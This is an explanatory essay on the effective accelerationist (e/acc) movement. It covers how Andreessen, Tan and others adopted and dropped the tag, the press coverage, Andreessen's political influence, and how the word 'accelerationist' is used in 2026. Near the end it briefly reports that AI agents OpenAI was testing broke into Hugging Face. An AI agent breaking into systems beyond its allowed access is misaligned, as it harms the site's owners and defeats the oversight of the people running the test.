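On 30 December 2023, another Business Insider article, quoted in Language Log's *Effective X*, called e/acc's exact origins "unclear", although the founders had published dated principles and Forbes had named one of the founders. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, from 2025, correctly places Andreessen later, describing him as "only formalizing and articulating a position" that had already caught on among technology executives and Twitter jokers.

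The tag played a smaller part in the confusion than the manifesto did. Smith opens with founders replacing their Bored Ape pictures with "e/acc", but he bases his claim about inspiration on the manifesto. Still, the tag doesn't show who coined it, and people who first saw it beside Andreessen's name could easily have assumed that he did.

### How much did the tag itself do?

ChatGPT's success, the pause letter, the extinction statement, the manifesto and Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI might each have brought e/acc attention in 2023 even if no investor had added the tag to their profile.

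The reports of 28 July and 7 September came before the manifesto, the party and the dismissal, so none of those can have caused them. ChatGPT's success helps explain why an editor would want a story about AI ideologies that summer, but not why the story was about e/acc. The news in both reports was that important people had put the word in their profiles, so the tag brought the movement at least some of its early coverage.

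The tag's effect is almost impossible to isolate from mid-October onward, because by then Andreessen had joined the founders' conversations, praised them in the manifesto and had the tag in his profile. In November he also posted the movement's name. Roose gives the best account of how a sceptical reporter changed his mind. He puts the Twitter Spaces first and treats the tag as a supporting detail, mentioning it in brackets with the patron saints.

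Most of the coverage in November and December would probably have appeared without the tag. Reporters had a party with a famous musician, a boardroom fight at the best-known AI company and an unmasking to write about, and the tag alone could hardly have attracted the same coverage. Andreessen also did little to explain the movement in writing. His Substack archive from March 2023 to July 2024 includes essays on unemployment, polarisation and fighting, but no title in it includes "e/acc".

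A researcher with enough old posts could get better evidence by comparing people who followed Andreessen or Tan with similar users who followed neither, to see whether the followers adopted the tag sooner after each man did. The researcher would first have to establish when each man adopted it, which is unclear from the known reports.

### Respectability and its price

The famous adopters made e/acc harder to ignore. Roose reports that by December 2023 officials in Washington were warning about its growing influence, which its supporters took as proof that they had "trolled the right people". Andreessen's and Tan's support also reassured founders, since it suggested that holding these opinions wouldn't put off investors. Deep Tech Week's 2026 speaker page for Verdon, *Beff Jezos*, still lists endorsements of e/acc among his credentials, alongside his research at Google X and more than $14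 million in early funding for Extropic.

The same names made the movement look like a rich men's cause from the start. In September, The Irish Times warned that a billionaire's utopia might not suit a worker who had lost a job to AI, or minorities whom biased systems treated unfairly. A Business Insider headline of 30 December claimed that the movement didn't care if AI replaced humans as long as its members could "make money from it". In January, the outlet observed more mildly that many of e/acc's proponents were investors, founders and engineers who would profit from faster progress.

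E/acc also inherited Andreessen's critics. In October 2023, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein criticized Andreessen's manifesto, arguing that "reactionary futurism" is "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice." He thought that showing so much contempt for society would turn people against growth. Two months later, Fortune (2023) quoted this argument and named Klein as one of e/acc's critics.

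Other criticism was about the movement's ideas, not its investors. Peter S. Park, an AI researcher who ran a safety advocacy group, told Roose that e/acc was "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI". The movement's founders had invited this criticism in 2022 by writing that they had no particular allegiance to biological life. More people heard about that sentence because Andreessen supported the movement.

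Elon Musk, the most famous technologist whom e/acc's supporters admired, wouldn't join. According to Business Insider, he told them that people needed to be careful "with this stuff", which was consistent with his signing the pause letter. Andreessen and Tan therefore remained the best-known names. Their support probably improved the movement's standing with founders and worsened it with the wider public. No poll measured either effect, and the evidence about the public comes mostly from columnists, who may have disliked the manifesto more than their readers did.

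### Do the adopters still display the tag?

Andreessen may have dropped the tag early. On 5 January 2024, Business Insider described him as someone "who at one time put 'e/acc' in his bio". Less than a month earlier, Roose had written that Andreessen's profile "now includes" it. If both were accurate, Andreessen deleted the tag in December or the first days of January, three to four months after The Irish Times reported it.

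The phrase "at one time put" isn't conclusive, because it might only mean that he had added the tag at some point. It is clearer about the tag's location. The Free Press also named the bio, which now looks more likely than the display name.

LunarCrush's copy of Marc Andreessen's profile from early 2026 shows his display name as "Marc Andreessen" followed by an American flag, with no "e/acc". The copy doesn't include his bio, so the tag could have appeared there.

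Tan's profile had no e/acc tag by April 2026, and Shkreli's apparently lost it between October 2025 and July 2026. No dated evidence shows that any of the three investors and entrepreneurs had the tag in late 2026. Verdon, who has more reason to keep the label, still appeared under the name Beff Jezos in 2026.

Andreessen kept talking about the ideas. In August 2025 his firm published Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, a podcast conversation whose description begins with the "thermodynamic roots" of e/acc. His 2020 slogan, "It's time to build", outlasted the tag in his public posts. He posted it on 6 November 2024, the day after the presidential election, and used it again in January 2026 about a planned city in California.

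Nobody has explained these deletions, but they may be routine, since Jones and Cotfas found that people often edit their profiles. A label that sets people apart for being excited about AI also becomes less useful once nearly every investor is.

Politics may have mattered to Tan. Schneider's *The Marriage of Platforms and Politics Is Complete* describes how Beff Jezos celebrated Donald Trump's victory in November 2024. On election night he posted a photograph of Trump, Musk and the sports executive Dana White with the caption "CEO, CMO, CTO of the USA", and the next day he declared America "back in the warm embrace of the techno-capital machine". The movement had once claimed to be evenly split between left and right, and a founder's open support for one party could have made the tag awkward for a San Francisco Democrat such as Tan. But Tan might have removed it months before the election,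 and the posts can't explain why Andreessen removed his if he did so in the winter of 2023–24.

### What influence did they gain, and did the tag help?

By September 2026 Andreessen had more formal influence than at any earlier time in his career. Spider's Web reports that he sat on the president's council on science and technology and on a Pentagon advisory body, and that he had been part of a Federal Reserve working group since July. He was also involved with DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, and called himself an "unpaid intern" there.

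Spider's Web, citing The New York Times, reports that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had become the largest disclosed donor of the current election cycle, with more than $115 million. George Soros had given just under $103 million and Musk $85 million. It also cites a Bloomberg report from February 2026 that White House officials and Republican congressional advisers make their "first call" to the firm before they do anything on AI. A former official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist could in practice veto regulatory proposals. The White House denies this.

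Jim O'Neill, whom The New Atlantis had named among e/acc's sympathisers, became deputy secretary of the federal health department in 2025 and was also acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for some months. He had worked in government long before e/acc existed.

The tag appears to explain little, if anything, about these careers. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen*, the magazine's entry for him in its 2024 and 2025 lists of powerful business people, attributes his importance to the web browser he co-created and a firm with $44 billion under management. A politician has those reasons to take Andreessen's call, along with $115 million in donations, and the tag he once put in his bio adds no further reason.

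Other people's careers also suggest that the tag was neither necessary nor sufficient for influence in Washington. Musk kept his distance from e/acc but was beside Trump on election night. David Sacks became the White House's adviser on AI, though no known report shows the tag in his profile. Tan had the tag for months at least, and he was still running Y Combinator in March 2026.

The strongest case for some effect is indirect. By associating with e/acc in 2023, Andreessen became the best-known spokesman for the view that AI should advance faster, which may have made him an obvious choice for a president who agreed. But his essay on AI and his manifesto would have done that without the tag, and far more people in government probably read one of them than noticed his bio.

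### Did the political bet pay off?

Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media argues that the accelerationists defeated themselves by supporting Trump. The headline calls Trump a "decel president", turning e/acc's own insult against the movement. According to a summary on the news site Techmeme, Maiberg argues that Trump "instigated a brain drain and tariffs that hurt tech companies". The summary also includes Musk among the effective accelerationists, though he had distanced himself from them, so by then the label had widened to cover rich technologists who supported Trump.

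Maiberg's argument is strongest when judged by what Andreessen had asked for. In their Little Tech Agenda, published four months before the election, he and Horowitz called for more skilled immigration and praised government investment in research. A brain drain damages both. Tariffs also fit poorly with the founders' theory that officials can't steer a complex economy, because a tariff is an official's decision about what people should buy and where.

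The bet looks much better on AI rules. Kang (2025), in *From A.I. to Chips, Big Tech Is Getting What It Wants From Trump*, agrees that the president began by raising Apple's costs through tariffs and continuing the fight to break up Meta. But she found that by late December 2025 he had backed policies under which the industry could grow "unfettered", and that this alliance worried some conservatives. Earlier that month he had signed an order calling for "one minimally burdensome national standard for AI" in place of varied state laws. Andreessen posted about the order on X, writing "It's time to win AI." His firm had spent much of 2024 fighting a proposed AI law in California.

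Other writers go further. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the second Trump administration is guided by "tech accelerationism", and Xataka wrote in 2026 that accelerationism had become official national policy. These claims don't directly contradict Maiberg, because they mainly concern AI and the power of technology companies, while he also considers scientists and trade.

Xataka's example shows how far this policy was from e/acc's theory. The Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A judge has since blocked much of the measure as retaliation. A government that punishes a developer for its terms of sale is steering the market, and the founders had argued that governments do this badly.

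The bet was therefore a good way to stop new obligations on AI developers, but a poor way to get open trade and a steady supply of foreign scientists. Andreessen wanted all three, and his donations for the 2026 elections suggest that he thought stopping new obligations was worth paying for again.

### Who is an "accelerationist" in 2026?

The argument about slowing AI returned in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked the industry to pace its progress, and Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy, as the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk summarised it. ChinaTalk's speakers discussed a reply Sacks had written and how many cancer cures might be lost to an eighteen-month pause. Andreessen had argued similarly in his 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would cause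 deaths.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, told ChinaTalk that he didn't like to use "doomer", e/acc's 2023 insult for people who feared that AI could cause human extinction. He and the writer Jasmine Sun used "safetyists" instead. Lambert avoided the insult even though he disagrees with these people and thinks the leap from a hacking incident to human extinction is very large.

"Accelerationist" was in wider use than ever, and often referred to donors. Xataka reports that a political fund financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised more than $75 million to oppose AI regulation, compared with $20 million from Anthropic on the other side. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz had presented itself as defending small companies against large ones, but it was now financing a fund alongside an executive of the best-known AI company.

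In *Failing the Future*, Leicht calls the people behind this kind of spending "the accelerationists". He argues that their attacks on Alex Bores, a New York politician who favours AI regulation, brought donations to Bores's campaign. Other politicians might conclude that "picking a fight with the accelerationists" is a quick way to get free publicity. Leicht admits that Bores might lose and that people would go on disputing what the money had achieved. If he is right, the movement's opponents can now use the label to raise money.

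Some critics think the labels hide how much the camps share. Xataka cites Gebru, who had mocked e/acc's first announcement in 2022, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They see the argument as a dispute between people who all expect superintelligence soon but disagree about its speed. They say this dispute leaves little attention for harms that AI already does, such as bias and disinformation.

Rao (2026) even claims the word "accelerationist" for Amodei's side in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. The essay's subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", plays on a military saying that people who don't rush make fewer mistakes and finish sooner.
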